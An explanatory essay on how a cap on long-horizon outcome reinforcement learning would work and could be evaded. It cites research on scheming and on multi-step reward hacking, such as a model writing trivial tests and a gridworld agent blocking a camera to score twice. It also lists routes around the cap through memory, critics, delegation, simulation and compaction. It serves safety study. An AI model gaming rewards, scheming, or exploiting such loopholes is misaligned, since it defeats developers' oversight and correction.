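# How a cap on long-horizon outcome reinforcement learning could be evaded

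## What would the cap limit, and why would anyone want it?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring procedure scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply reinforcement learning to language models after first training them to predict text. A cap on long-horizon outcome reinforcement learning would be a promise that no score will depend on what an action led to in the distant future.

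The cap is a rule that a developer could commit to. The hope is that it would make models less prone to scheming (behaving well in training to gain power or pursue other goals later) and to cheating on the score in slow, roundabout ways.

### How training looks ahead

An agent might manage an online shop for 30 days. Its *actions* would include setting prices, ordering stock, writing product descriptions and answering customers. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action. In a language model, the policy is the trained network, so changing the policy means changing the network. A *reward* is the number that training assigns to what the agent did, such as the shop's profit for the day. An *episode* is the stretch of activity that the developer treats as one unit of training, which here could be the whole 30 days or a single day.

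Training does not simply chase the next reward. It pushes up the *return*, the sum of present and future rewards, usually with a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on to the end of the episode. Suppose that on day 3 the agent pays $200 to switch to a better supplier, which brings in an extra $20 a day from day 11 to day 30. Whether training encourages this switch depends on γ, even though the shop's actual income and spending stay the same. With γ = 1, a late dollar counts as much as an early one, so the switch earns $400 for $200 and training encourages it. With γ = 0.9 per day, the later income counts as only about $76, so the switch loses $124. With γ = 0, the later income doesn't count at all, and the loss is the full $200.

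Training on long-run outcomes also requires working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result. This is called *credit assignment*, and it quickly becomes hard, since a month of shopkeeping may contain thousands of actions and end in a single profit figure. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty of separating the contributions of different actions as a major bottleneck in training agents on long interactions, because it makes the training signal so noisy. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two resulting problems. Training penalises correct early actions when the attempt ends in failure, and when few attempts succeed, most attempts teach the model almost nothing. The paper's method divides a long task at milestones and gives credit for progress within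 each segment. On long tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent navigates through text, it reached a 92.9% success rate, against 53.5% for GRPO, a widely used training method. Engineers therefore have a reason unrelated to safety to shorten the gap between an action and its reward.

The distinction between outcome and process rewards also matters for the cap. An *outcome reward* is a score based on what an action led to, such as a profit, a program that passes its tests, or a customer who comes back. A *process reward* is a score for a single step, based only on the step itself, as when a reviewer marks a reply to a customer for accuracy and courtesy without waiting to see what the customer does.

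### A sample cap

A developer might promise that "no action may be rewarded for results that arrive more than one day later". One day is the *nominal horizon*, the length as defined by the promise's wording. Another developer might set the limit at 50 steps instead.

Under the one-day version, the shop's developer would train the agent one day at a time. The agent starts work in the shop on some morning of the month, the developer scores its actions by results that arrive within a day, and the episode ends. Profit on day 12 cannot affect the score for anything the agent did on day 3. The developer can still use process rewards, as well as outcome rewards that arrive within the day.

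The supplier switch now counts only as a $200 loss, which shows one possible downside of a cap. A short window also hides delayed harm. If the agent sells shoddy goods, it gets credit for today's sales without being penalized for the complaints that arrive next week.

### Long episodes and scheming

The first argument for accepting such losses is about the goals a model acquires in training. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023), a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated a roughly 25% chance of scheming for a model that is goal-directed, aware of its own situation, somewhat better than human level, and trained by standard methods on varied, long-horizon, real-world tasks. He wrote that training on shorter-horizon tasks might be one fairly simple way to reduce the risk.

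A schemer performs well in training to help itself or other AI systems gain power later. This only makes sense if the model has a goal that extends beyond the episode, which here means the period over which training actually pressures the model to optimise. A model whose only goal is a good score in the current episode would have little use for power after it ends.

Carlsmith starts with a reason to doubt that longer episodes make the dangerous sort of goal more likely. If an episode lasts a month, each update to the model depends only on consequences up to a month after the action. Training therefore exerts no direct pressure to care about the following year, let alone, in his example, about distant galaxies in the year five trillion. A model that openly gave up reward within the month for the sake of those galaxies would score worse. The same is true of a five-minute episode, so on the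 most basic argument, episode length makes no difference.

He nevertheless thinks that fairly long episodes raise the probability "at least somewhat". One reason is that training may not be able to swap one goal for another while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If so, to produce a schemer, training must also develop what the model needs to pursue a distant goal, such as attention to far-off consequences, beliefs about what those consequences will be, and rules of thumb for planning. A model that has worked through month-long episodes will already have more of these. Carlsmith adds, as an especially speculative possibility, that longer episodes may lead a model to think more about what happens after they end.

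He admits that the rest of his argument is intuition. He has a "very hazy" sense that a model under pressure to care about a month or a year would more easily come to optimise over the indefinite future than a model under pressure to care about five minutes, but he does not know how to justify this. Appealing to simplicity doesn't obviously help, since neither "five minutes" nor "a month" is a much simpler idea than the other.

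A stronger argument in the same discussion doesn't depend on any theory of how goals form. If an episode lasts a month, a model whose only goal is reward within that episode has an incentive to support an attempt to seize control of the reward process, provided the attempt would increase its reward within the month. With a one-day episode, the attempt would have to do so within the day. A cap that actually shortened the horizon would therefore reduce this danger even if Carlsmith's vaguer suspicions are wrong.

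But even with a cap, developers would still want agents that are good at long-term work. Carlsmith's example is a model meant to maximise a company's profit over the next year. Letting the model act, waiting a year to reward it, and then repeating the process would take far too long. The developer can instead reward short-term behaviour that it judges will lead to profit later. This might only teach the model to please the judge. If it works as intended, though, the developer has deliberately given the model a goal that extends beyond the episode, and the length of the episode no longer limits how far ahead the model looks.

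Carlsmith thinks such models are also at risk of scheming, partly because a judge's forecasts are noisier than real results. A judge may be able to predict that a model's conduct will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm to others, so the training cannot easily distinguish a goal that includes avoiding the harm from one that ignores it. A cap on outcome rewards therefore protects less against scheming than it may seem to, unless the developer also stops trying to instil long-term goals by other means.

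### Multi-step reward hacking

The second argument doesn't depend on any view about a model's inner goals. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes combining short-sighted training with an overseer's far-sighted approval, distinguishes two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action scores well, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy takes several steps, and at least two of them are each necessary but not enough alone.

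Suppose the shop agent's reward is the result of a customer survey at the end of the month. From day 2 the agent enrols every customer who leaves a glowing review in a "customer panel", and on day 28 it sends the survey only to the panel. The panel doesn't raise the reward without the survey, and a survey sent to every customer would include the unhappy ones. If the developer trains on the whole month, the enrolments on day 2 get credit for the good result, but if the developer trains one day at a time, they get none. A single day is also too short to build the panel.

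Farquhar and colleagues give several reasons why longer horizons make this kind of cheating harder to catch. The agent has time to tamper with the tools of oversight, has many more combinations of actions to choose from, and can reach situations that people do not know well. Overseers usually correct bad behaviour by changing the reward so that it no longer encourages that behaviour, but they cannot do this if they do not notice the problem. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. In Go this is harmless because the rules define winning perfectly. Where the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, an equally baffling strategy could be a discovery or an exploit, and an overseer may be unable to tell which.

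They also produced the effect on a small scale. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The scoring rewarded tests that were valid and correct but did not check whether they were thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that trivial code would pass. Its measured reward rose while its score on separate, high-quality tests stayed low.

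The researchers built this setting to invite the hack, so it shows that the mechanism works but is little evidence of how often it occurs elsewhere. It also shows a weakness in any cap measured in days. The whole hack took two steps, and a language model can write a few tests and a short program in minutes, so a one-day cap would not prevent it. Multi-step hacking is the strongest argument for a cap when the limit is one or a few steps. The argument weakens as the cap allows more actions, and a one-day cap allows a great many.

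### What developers promise, and what they do

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, does not limit training horizon or outcome rewards. Its thresholds concern what models can do, such as help make biological weapons, carry out sabotage or automate research. If a competitor adopted a cap first, it could trigger a provision under which Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's standard. The provision applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that the competitor has put a significantly better safeguard in place, and could copy it at similar or lower cost. It does not necessarily require Anthropic to delay development.

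The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) likewise centres on capabilities that could cause severe harm. The company has since restricted reinforcement learning directly, on grounds other than horizon. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that the company had paused such training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. The post sets conditions for monitoring, alignment and security, but none of them limits horizon. For example, monitoring is mandatory whenever a model above a certain capability trains with tools, however long the task lasts. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before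 continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such documentation could easily include a horizon limit.

Anthropic also paused training in higher-risk environments for several weeks, choosing the environments by risk rather than length, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislating "speed limits" on how fast AI may improve itself. Farquhar and colleagues, who invented the short-sighted method, advised in 2025 against using it to train the systems of the day, because the dangers were still limited and performance might suffer.

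Developers are moving towards training on longer tasks. *T1* (2026), from a team led by the Chinese company Tencent, trained a model on command-line tasks that could run to 300 tool calls or more. The reward was purely outcome-based and came from running each task's own checking program. The model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a benchmark of long command-line tasks. *Long-MDR* (2026) used a similar approach to train research agents on tasks with more than 75 rounds of tool use, lengthening the tasks gradually because a model wastes long attempts early in training. A cap of 50 steps would forbid the longest tasks in both runs if the reward waits for the end, but a cap of one day might forbid none of them, since software can run 300 commands in an afternoon.

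*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, 2026) describes an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published research result, with a person checking in once a day. The one-day cap would start to bind on work like this. Nobody retrained the model during the run, but agents already do jobs that outlast the cap, and a developer that wants them to do those jobs better has an obvious reason to train on the results.

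### Evasion and accident

A developer could deliberately get around the cap while keeping every episode to one day. It could advertise one-day training for the shop agent, let each day's agent leave notes for the next, and arrange the scoring so that the month's profit still shaped the notes.

The same thing can happen without any intent to deceive. An engineer who finds that the agent learns too slowly may add a component that predicts future profit and rewards the agent for raising the prediction. The engineer sees this as a routine fix for poor credit assignment and may never consider the cap. The effect on the model may be the same as in the deliberate case, but the remedy must differ, because a rule against bad faith would cover only deliberate evasion.

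Distant results can still influence training in five main ways. Memory can link short episodes into a long one. A learned critic, a model that estimates future reward, can turn a distant result into an immediate score. An overseer's approval can reflect how earlier actions turned out. A new model can copy one that was trained without a cap. And a developer can train many models within the cap, watch how they perform over months, and keep the best ones.

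## When does training look further ahead than the cap says?

A developer can call any stretch of activity an episode, but the name does not determine which consequences affect the training. Checking the one-day cap on the shop agent therefore requires finding out how long after an action its consequences can still affect the training.

### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit that ends with a reward and that the developer has decided to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with one user. The *incentivized episode* is the span over which training actively penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. To find it, one has to look at the updates to the model and work out how long after an action a consequence can occur and still affect them.

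In his example, training runs from January 1 to July 1, 2023. The incentivized episode then lasts at most six months, whatever the developer calls an episode, because no update can respond to anything that happens after training ends. It may be much shorter. If the shop's developer trains for six months but scores each action only by that day's results, and the algorithm passes no credit from one day to another, the incentivized episode is one day.

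The two episodes often coincide, partly because many training environments reset between episodes, so nothing the agent does in one can affect the next. The shop does not reset overnight, so an agent that pays for a better supplier on day 3 makes the shop more profitable on day 12. That alone does not break the cap, since an algorithm can credit day 12's profit only to day 12's actions. Whether it does so depends on its details, as tests on very simple agents have shown. Carlsmith recommends both studying the training process closely and running experiments.

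He also gives a case where the label "episode" can mislead. Language models learn to predict the next token, a chunk of text that is often only a few characters long. A transformer, the standard design for these models, reuses what it computes for one token when it predicts later ones, so training shapes those computations to help with the later tokens too. Calling each prediction an episode could therefore wrongly suggest that training never pushes the model to prepare for anything further on.

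Forecasts are harder to classify. Suppose the agent acts on Monday, a person predicts on Tuesday how much money the action will have made by Friday, and the developer updates the model on Wednesday. If the prediction is perfect, the update is the same as if the developer had waited for Friday's result. Carlsmith nevertheless leaves predicted consequences out of the incentivized episode, because he counts a consequence only if it happens before an update and influences it.

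For a cap, it matters where the forecaster's skill comes from. If the forecaster has seen how a hundred earlier supplier switches turned out, the score reflects real distant results, though not the results of this switch. The *effective horizon* includes such cases, because it is how far ahead outcomes can lie and still shape the training signal by any path. If a distant result had come out differently, and training would then have encouraged the action that led to it, or other actions of the same kind, more or less than it did, the effective horizon reaches at least as far as that result. A forecaster whom the developer corrects every month against the shop's accounts therefore extends the effective horizon, while one who reasons from general knowledge and never sees those accounts does not.

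### An objection to the concept

A commenter on Carlsmith's section argued that the concept of the incentivized episode is confused. Carlsmith describes it as a span beyond which we know "by definition" that training does not directly pressure the model to care. The commenter replied that we can only define which consequences create the incentives, and that what they incentivise is a matter of fact. A developer could reward behaviour today that suggests the model cares about next year, or could use tools to examine the model's internal workings and reward patterns that amount to such caring. Training would then directly target long-term goals, although no consequence beyond today affected any update. The commenter suggested the name "incentivizing episode" and thought that whether the pressure is direct doesn't matter, since keeping x small also keeps x² small, whichever of the two is being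 adjusted.

The objection is right about goals, and Carlsmith concedes part of it. He accepts that a longer-term goal sometimes earns more reward than a short-term one, and that it is then natural to describe training as pushing directly towards that goal. He still calls such a goal "beyond-episode" because what happens after the episode does not itself affect the updates.

A cap can survive this criticism because it is a rule about which consequences may feed into training, and the causal part of Carlsmith's definition is enough for that. But a developer cannot infer from a one-day incentivized episode that the model's goals extend no further than a day. Carlsmith compares training to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected anyone for effects a trillion years away, yet some people care about what happens then.

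### Which later rewards count

The causal question also has a mathematical form. Farquhar and colleagues compare three training objectives. Let s₀ be the agent's present situation and a an action it could take there. "Argmax" picks out the action that makes the expression after it largest. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy π such that

π(s₀) = argmaxₐ ( r(s₀, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …] )

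Here E means the expected value, an average over the ways things might go, and the sum runs to the end of the episode. Myopic optimization drops everything after the immediate reward:

π(s₀) = argmaxₐ r(s₀, a)

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, adds an overseer's judgement:

π(s₀) = argmaxₐ ( rᴵ(s₀, a) + rᴬ(s₀, a) )

The term rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The supplier switch on day 3 has an immediate reward of −200. An overseer who expects it to bring in $400 might give it an approval of 400, for a total of 200, so training would encourage the switch. The overseer has to make this estimate without checking what the switch led to.

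A MONA agent can therefore act with the future in mind. The MONA post calls the foresight that comes from the overseer "foresight-via-reward" and the foresight that comes from the later terms in the ordinary objective "foresight-via-optimization". MONA removes only the second kind. The agent learns plans that made sense to the overseer in advance, and it isn't rewarded for a plan just because the plan scores well later.

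Replacing outcome rewards with process rewards does not by itself limit how far ahead training looks. In the main comparisons, the researchers gave the ordinary agents and the MONA agents the same step-by-step feedback, and changed only whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. The ordinary agents still learned multi-step hacks. Suppose a reviewer marks the shop agent's replies each day for accuracy and courtesy, and the developer trains on the whole month's marks. Training then rewards the agent for anything it does on day 2 that raises its marks on day 28, such as driving away customers who ask awkward questions. The effective horizon is a month, even though no reward depends on sales, complaints or any other business result.

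### The path from an action to a reward

Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper states the difference in terms of incentives. It uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each decision to the things it affects. The *utility nodes* for a decision are the rewards that its training tries to increase. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if it could get more utility by controlling that thing directly. The proof relies on an earlier result that such an incentive exists exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to a utility node.

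In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the present situation, which changes the next situation, and so on until some later reward:

action → situation now → next situation → … → later situation → later reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward in the episode is a utility node, so the agent has a control incentive over every situation and reward along the way. Under MONA, the only utility nodes for an action are the immediate reward and the approval, and the action affects both. No utility node lies downstream of the later rewards, so the theorem implies that the agent has a control incentive over the present situation, the immediate reward and the approval, but over nothing later.

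The agent's actions have the same effects with or without the cap. The shop agent's customer panel still improves the survey on day 28, and a one-day cap only stops the survey score from counting when the agent is trained on its day-2 enrolments. Each way around the cap lets the distant result count again by another route, such as a score that already includes it.

The theorem doesn't remove the agent's incentive to manipulate the approval by making an action look more promising than it is. Even without an incentive to set up a hack, the agent could learn to do so by accident if the setup happened to score well at the time. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for a hack, because long-term schemes that look good but are bad should be hard to find by chance. They also acknowledge that a model might think about its own goals and choose an action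 that commits its later selves to pursuing them, even though training never encouraged this.

### Looking ahead by M steps

Most caps would allow more than the immediate reward. For these, Farquhar and colleagues define *M-step myopia*, in which the reward counts for M further steps and approval takes over after that. The agent maximises

E[rᴵ₀ + γrᴵ₁ + γ²rᴵ₂ + … + γᴹrᴵ_M] + rᴬ

where the overseer gives the approval rᴬ at step M + 1. This cuts off sharply, whereas a discount factor only fades. With γ = 0.9 per day, a reward 30 days away still counts at about 4% of its value, so a developer could not honestly present heavy discounting as a one-day cap.

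How steps are counted also matters when M is small. With M = 1, the formula includes two rewards, the present one and the next, but in the paper's gridworld experiments a horizon of 1 means the immediate reward alone. A "one-step" limit would therefore allow the two-step coding hack described earlier if steps were counted as in the formula.

When the window is longer than a single step, results beyond it can also affect training indirectly. Suppose training scores each action in the shop by results up to three days later. Training on day 3's action ignores day 9's profit, but it does take account of what the agent does on day 6, and training has shaped that behaviour using profits up to day 9. Farquhar and colleagues describe the resulting dynamics as hard to predict, though probably more benign than plain long-horizon optimisation. The agent could even learn to restrict its own later actions.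 If it tends to spend money on day 6 that brings in profit on day 9, training on day 3's action counts the spending but not the profit, so it might encourage the agent to lock the budget on day 3. In the discussion under the researchers' post, one commenter compared this to economic models in which each generation maximises its own welfare and may try to limit what the next can do.

A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and more likely to hack, but not always. The paper constructs a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a tempting path and ends with a total of −91.

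### The blocked camera

The clearest evidence about horizon length comes from Camera Dropbox, a toy environment in which Farquhar and colleagues could vary the horizon step by step. An agent moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The episode ends as soon as a camera pointed at the hole detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in only one box, but if it first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push both into the hole and score twice.

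The researchers computed the best policy for every horizon from 1 step to the full 50. They added approval based on how valuable each situation would be to an agent that behaves as intended. With a horizon of 1, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, at some horizons it performed well without blocking the camera.

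They then made the hack harder by using translucent boxes, so that it took up to three to block the camera. When the hack took longer, the agent could be trained with a longer horizon before it learned the hack. This suggests that a cap can be useful without being as short as possible. But the safe limit depends on the length of the hack, which the researchers could work out from their own grid but a developer in the real world would not know. The researchers recommend a conservative estimate.

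A neural network trained by a common reinforcement learning algorithm behaved similarly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reanalysed the original team's released data, without running a new replication, and reported hacking in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA with perfect approval. The original team also noted that one of its three ordinary training runs never learned the hack. When the team started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the habit. MONA thus keeps an agent from discovering a hack and also stops rewarding one it already knows.

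### What should the limit count?

In the gridworld, a step is one move. A cap on real training also needs a unit, and a badly chosen one can leave the whole month within the limit. If the shop agent takes about 80 actions a day, it takes about 2,400 in a month.

**Tokens** measure how much the model writes. A limit of 50,000 tokens covers about one day if the agent writes 600 tokens of reasoning and instructions for each action, but it covers the month if the agent writes terse commands of 20 tokens each. The agent can also wait until day 30 with an instruction of only a few tokens. A limit based on the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once, has the same problems, plus others that arise from memory.

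A **turn** is usually an action followed by a response from the environment. At one action per turn, a limit of 50 turns covers less than the shop's first day. The developer can extend this to 50 days by letting the agent submit a whole day's actions as a list in one turn. There may be innocent reasons to do this. When a commenter asked how MONA would work for an agent that uses a computer, someone replying under the post advised against treating each click as a step and suggested perhaps 100 basic actions at a time. Fifty such steps would be 5,000 basic actions, or about two months in the shop.

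A cap on **wall-clock time** is harder to evade when the customers are real. If a complaint takes a week to arrive, the developer can't make it arrive sooner by grouping the actions differently, so a one-day limit keeps it out of the score.

With **simulated time**, that protection disappears. If simulated customers let the developer run a month of trading in 15 minutes, a year takes three hours, and eight years fit into one day. The agent's panel enrolments on simulated day 2 then get credit for the survey on day 28, which arrives 13 minutes later. Simulation is also the obvious choice for a developer who wants to train on year-long outcomes without waiting a year for each one. Farquhar and colleagues note that scoring an agent on a perfect simulation of its own future conduct would create much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. Real simulators are imperfect, which helps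 a little, because the agent cannot learn to exploit anything they leave out. A cap could count simulated days instead of real ones. This works well for the shop, but a task such as proving a theorem has no calendar, so the cap would have to count steps instead.

### Very large steps

Steps can also be too big. Suppose the shop agent writes a program that sets prices, enrols satisfied customers and sends out the survey for the next 30 days. Writing and launching it could count as a single action. If the developer then waits for the month's result and scores the program, the training is still formally myopic, since it rewards one action for its immediate result. But that action contains both parts of the survey hack, so the multi-step hack has become a single-step one, and MONA doesn't protect against those.

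The coding experiment contained a smaller case of the same thing. Instead of solving the problem, the model could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. This hack took a single step, so a short horizon could not prevent it. The researchers instead relied on a penalty for long code, which kept the hack from increasing the model's reward.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to shrink the step until the overseer can evaluate it accurately and it is safely smaller than any step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. For the shop, a single price change qualifies, and a list of tomorrow's prices with reasons might too. A month-long program probably does not, unless the overseer can work out from the code how it will affect the survey. The limit depends on the agent as well as the task. A weak agent might safely take long steps, but the researchers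 expect that for strongly superhuman systems the safe size could be very restrictive and may be unknown.

This advice protects better than a fixed number of turns or tokens, but it is hard to write into a commitment because two overseers may disagree about what they can evaluate, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to overstate what it can evaluate.

### Delegation

A developer can also keep every model's step count low by dividing the work. A manager model might hand each day's trading to a new sub-agent, which takes 40 steps and reports back. After 30 days, the manager has taken 30 steps and each sub-agent has taken 40, so all of them meet a 50-step cap. Together they have taken 1,230 steps, and the developer can reward the manager for the whole month's profit.

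Researchers already count steps this way for ordinary engineering reasons. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains a main agent that sends research tasks to several sub-agents at once. Each call to a sub-agent counts as one step by the main agent, and the reward depends on the final outcome of the task. The paper also measures the *critical path*, which includes the longest branch of sub-agent work at each hand-off. In the shop example, where the sub-agents work one after another, this kind of count gives 30 + 30 × 40 = 1,230 steps, which is clearly over the cap. If 30 sub-agents worked side by side on the same day, the critical path would be short, as it should be here, because extra workers do not by themselves push the results further into the future.

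The developer can train only the model that directs the sub-agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes a system that does this and keeps the sub-agents frozen. It also notes that industrial systems can grow to hundreds of agents. A developer who trained a system that large in this way could truthfully report that nearly all its models had received no long-horizon training, even if the directing model had received a great deal.

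Older research on hierarchical reinforcement learning deliberately divided work this way. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a design in which a "Manager" acts on a slower timescale than a "Worker" and learns to set the sub-goals that bring the most long-term value, without needing to master the Worker's individual actions. In the shop, such a manager could learn to ask one sub-agent for a panel of loyal customers and, weeks later, ask another to survey the panel. Each request looks reasonable on its own, and each sub-agent finishes within the limit. Only the manager's training connects the two requests, so the cap has to apply to the time from the manager's first request to the last result that affects its reward.

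## Can short episodes be chained through memory?

A developer can also divide a month's work by time instead of among several agents. Each morning a fresh copy of the shop agent starts with an empty context window, reads the notes that yesterday's copy left, trades for a day and writes notes for the next copy. Every episode lasts one day. Whether this keeps to the cap depends more on how the episodes are scored than on the notes. The notes give later copies information from earlier days, but an action on day 1 gets credit for results on day 28 only if training also passes reward back from later episodes to earlier ones.

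### The supplier note

Suppose that on day 1 the agent compares suppliers and writes down which ones deliver late. This costs 1 point of that day's reward, because the agent has less time for customers. On each of the 29 remaining days the note saves the agent from checking again, which is worth 0.5 points. If the developer scores each day separately, writing the note changes the score for day 1 by −1. If all 30 days share one reward, the note changes that reward by

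−1 + 29 × 0.5 = +13.5

The note has the same effect in the shop either way, but training discourages it when each day is scored separately and strongly encourages it when the days share a score.

The same arithmetic applies to a harmful note, such as the membership list of the customer panel, which would also bring a small loss today and a gain on day 28.

### Four ways to score the chain

The simplest chain gives every day the same final reward. The agent works for a month, the developer measures the result, and the algorithm uses that one number to update the model on each day's actions. The training software may store the month as 30 separate samples, but the effective horizon is still a month, because a better result on day 28 raises the score for the note the agent wrote on day 1.

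The developer could instead score each day on its own results and let only the notes pass from day to day. Day 12's profit then trains day 12's actions, including how the agent reads and uses the supplier note, but it does not train the agent's earlier writing of that note. The agent can still act on information from weeks ago, and it may still write good notes because it learned to do so before this training began. This arrangement stays within the cap unless later results affect the training of earlier actions in another way. For example, if the developer discards every month that ended in a loss and trains on the rest, day 28's result helps determine whether day 1's actions are used in training.

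A developer might also keep daily scores for trading but make an exception for the notes. The agent would write its note in a separate step at the end of the day, and the reward for that step would depend on how well later days go. The developer could truthfully say that every price change and every reply to a customer stays within the one-day limit. But later results would still train the step that determines what future copies of the agent will know. The strength of that training depends on how many later days count. If only the next day counts, the supplier note scores −0.5 and training discourages it. If three later days count, it scores +0.5, and if all 29 count, it scores +13.5.

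Memory can also persist outside the notes file. Contracts and customer panels carry over from day to day, and the agent could leave messages for itself in any text it can edit, such as a product description. Deleting the notes file would not remove these, but if each day is scored separately, later profit still doesn't directly affect the update for day 1. In the terms of *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), the incentive to invest in later days is *present* because investing would raise reward, but a myopic algorithm may keep it *hidden* from the learner. Carlsmith cites tests on very simple agents in which some algorithms failed to keep such an incentive hidden.

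Part of the difficulty is what the developer compares each day with. Suppose the developer runs several attempts at day 12 from the same morning, with the same notes, and compares them with one another. The saving from the supplier note then raises every attempt's score equally and cancels out. But if the developer compares day 12 with an average over many different months, the saving makes the day look unusually good, and training reinforces whatever the agent did that day, including writing any new notes.

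The network's weights can also serve as memory. If the developer updates the model every night, day 1's experience changes the model that trades on day 12, and erasing every file would not undo that. Day 12's profit arrives too late to alter the day 1 update, but it can influence later runs if the developer repeats the whole sequence many times and adjusts the starting model according to how well it performs after its nightly updates. This is an established form of *meta-reinforcement learning*, or training a model to learn quickly. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes meta-reinforcement learning as an outer loop that trains a general policy and an inner loop that adapts it.

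### Compaction and the shared reward

Training for language-model agents already commonly shares rewards across short segments, because a long task can produce more text than the context window holds. *Compaction* replaces the long working history with a short summary so that the model can continue. Researchers built the four methods described here to get past this context limit, not to evade a cap on horizon. The methods matter for the cap because they give early segments credit for the final result, which a month-long chain would also need to do.

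SUPO is a method from Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*. When the history reaches a set length, the system asks the model for a summary, clears the context, and restarts the model with the original task and the summary. At the end, an automatic check gives a reward R of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The paper's central theorem gives the *policy gradient*, the direction in which training should change the network. In simplified form it is

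∇J = E[ R × Σᵢ ( Σₜ ∇log π(action t in segment i) + ∇log π(summary i) ) ]

Here J is the expected reward, and ∇log π of an action or summary is the change to the network that makes that action or summary more likely. The inner sum covers the actions in one segment, and the outer sum covers all the segments, the last of which ends in an answer instead of a summary. The same R multiplies every term, so a correct answer at the end strengthens the first summary with the same weight as the last action. Because the theorem is an exact identity, cutting the task into segments does not reduce the average pressure to succeed on the whole task, though the agent can still lose information that a summary leaves out.

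In practice, SUPO replaces R with a score computed from eight attempts at the same task: each attempt's reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. The training software receives each segment as a separate sample. In one experiment, an inspector who checked only sample lengths would have found no sample much over 4,000 tokens, even though a task could span up to eight such segments.

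SUPO also excludes from training any attempt that runs out of steps or summaries before giving an answer. Lu and colleagues explain that training would otherwise punish long attempts that contained good summaries. On a search task, accuracy was 44% without this filter and 53% with it. The filter is a working example of the side path described above, because whether training uses the beginning of an attempt depends on how the attempt ends.

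*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reading. The model reads a document in chunks of 5,000 tokens and overwrites a memory of 1,024 tokens after each chunk. It processes each chunk in an independent conversation, where it sees only the question, the current memory and the new text. A training document of 60,000 tokens makes a chain of about 12 conversations. In a final conversation, the model answers the question from the memory alone. Training applies the score for that answer to all the earlier conversations, whose memory updates earn no reward of their own.

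With the same reading procedure, reinforcement learning on the delayed reward raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 40% to 98% on tests of finding planted facts in 512,000 tokens of text. The 7-billion-parameter model improved only from 89% to 97%. Reading is an easier case than shopkeeping, because nothing the model writes in its memory can change the text still to come.

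CompactionRL trains coding agents, and its designers ran into a problem that bears directly on the cap. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, give one final reward to all the segments of a task, both the work and the summaries. They use a learned critic to work out how much credit each token deserves. If the algorithm treats each segment on its own, it places the final reward at the end of every segment. An early summary then looks as though it came just before the result, when thousands of tokens may lie between them. The researchers therefore shrink the credit for earlier segments:

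corrected credit = (γλ)ᴺ × credit calculated within the segment

N is the number of trained tokens in all later segments, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a setting that reduces credit with distance. If γλ were 0.9999, a segment with 20,000 trained tokens after it would keep about 14% of its credit. Without the correction, the larger of the two models scored 63.0% instead of 66.4% on one coding benchmark and 22.5% instead of 26.2% on another. Although the training samples were short, the researchers had to restore the true distance for the method to work best. The method has since been used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

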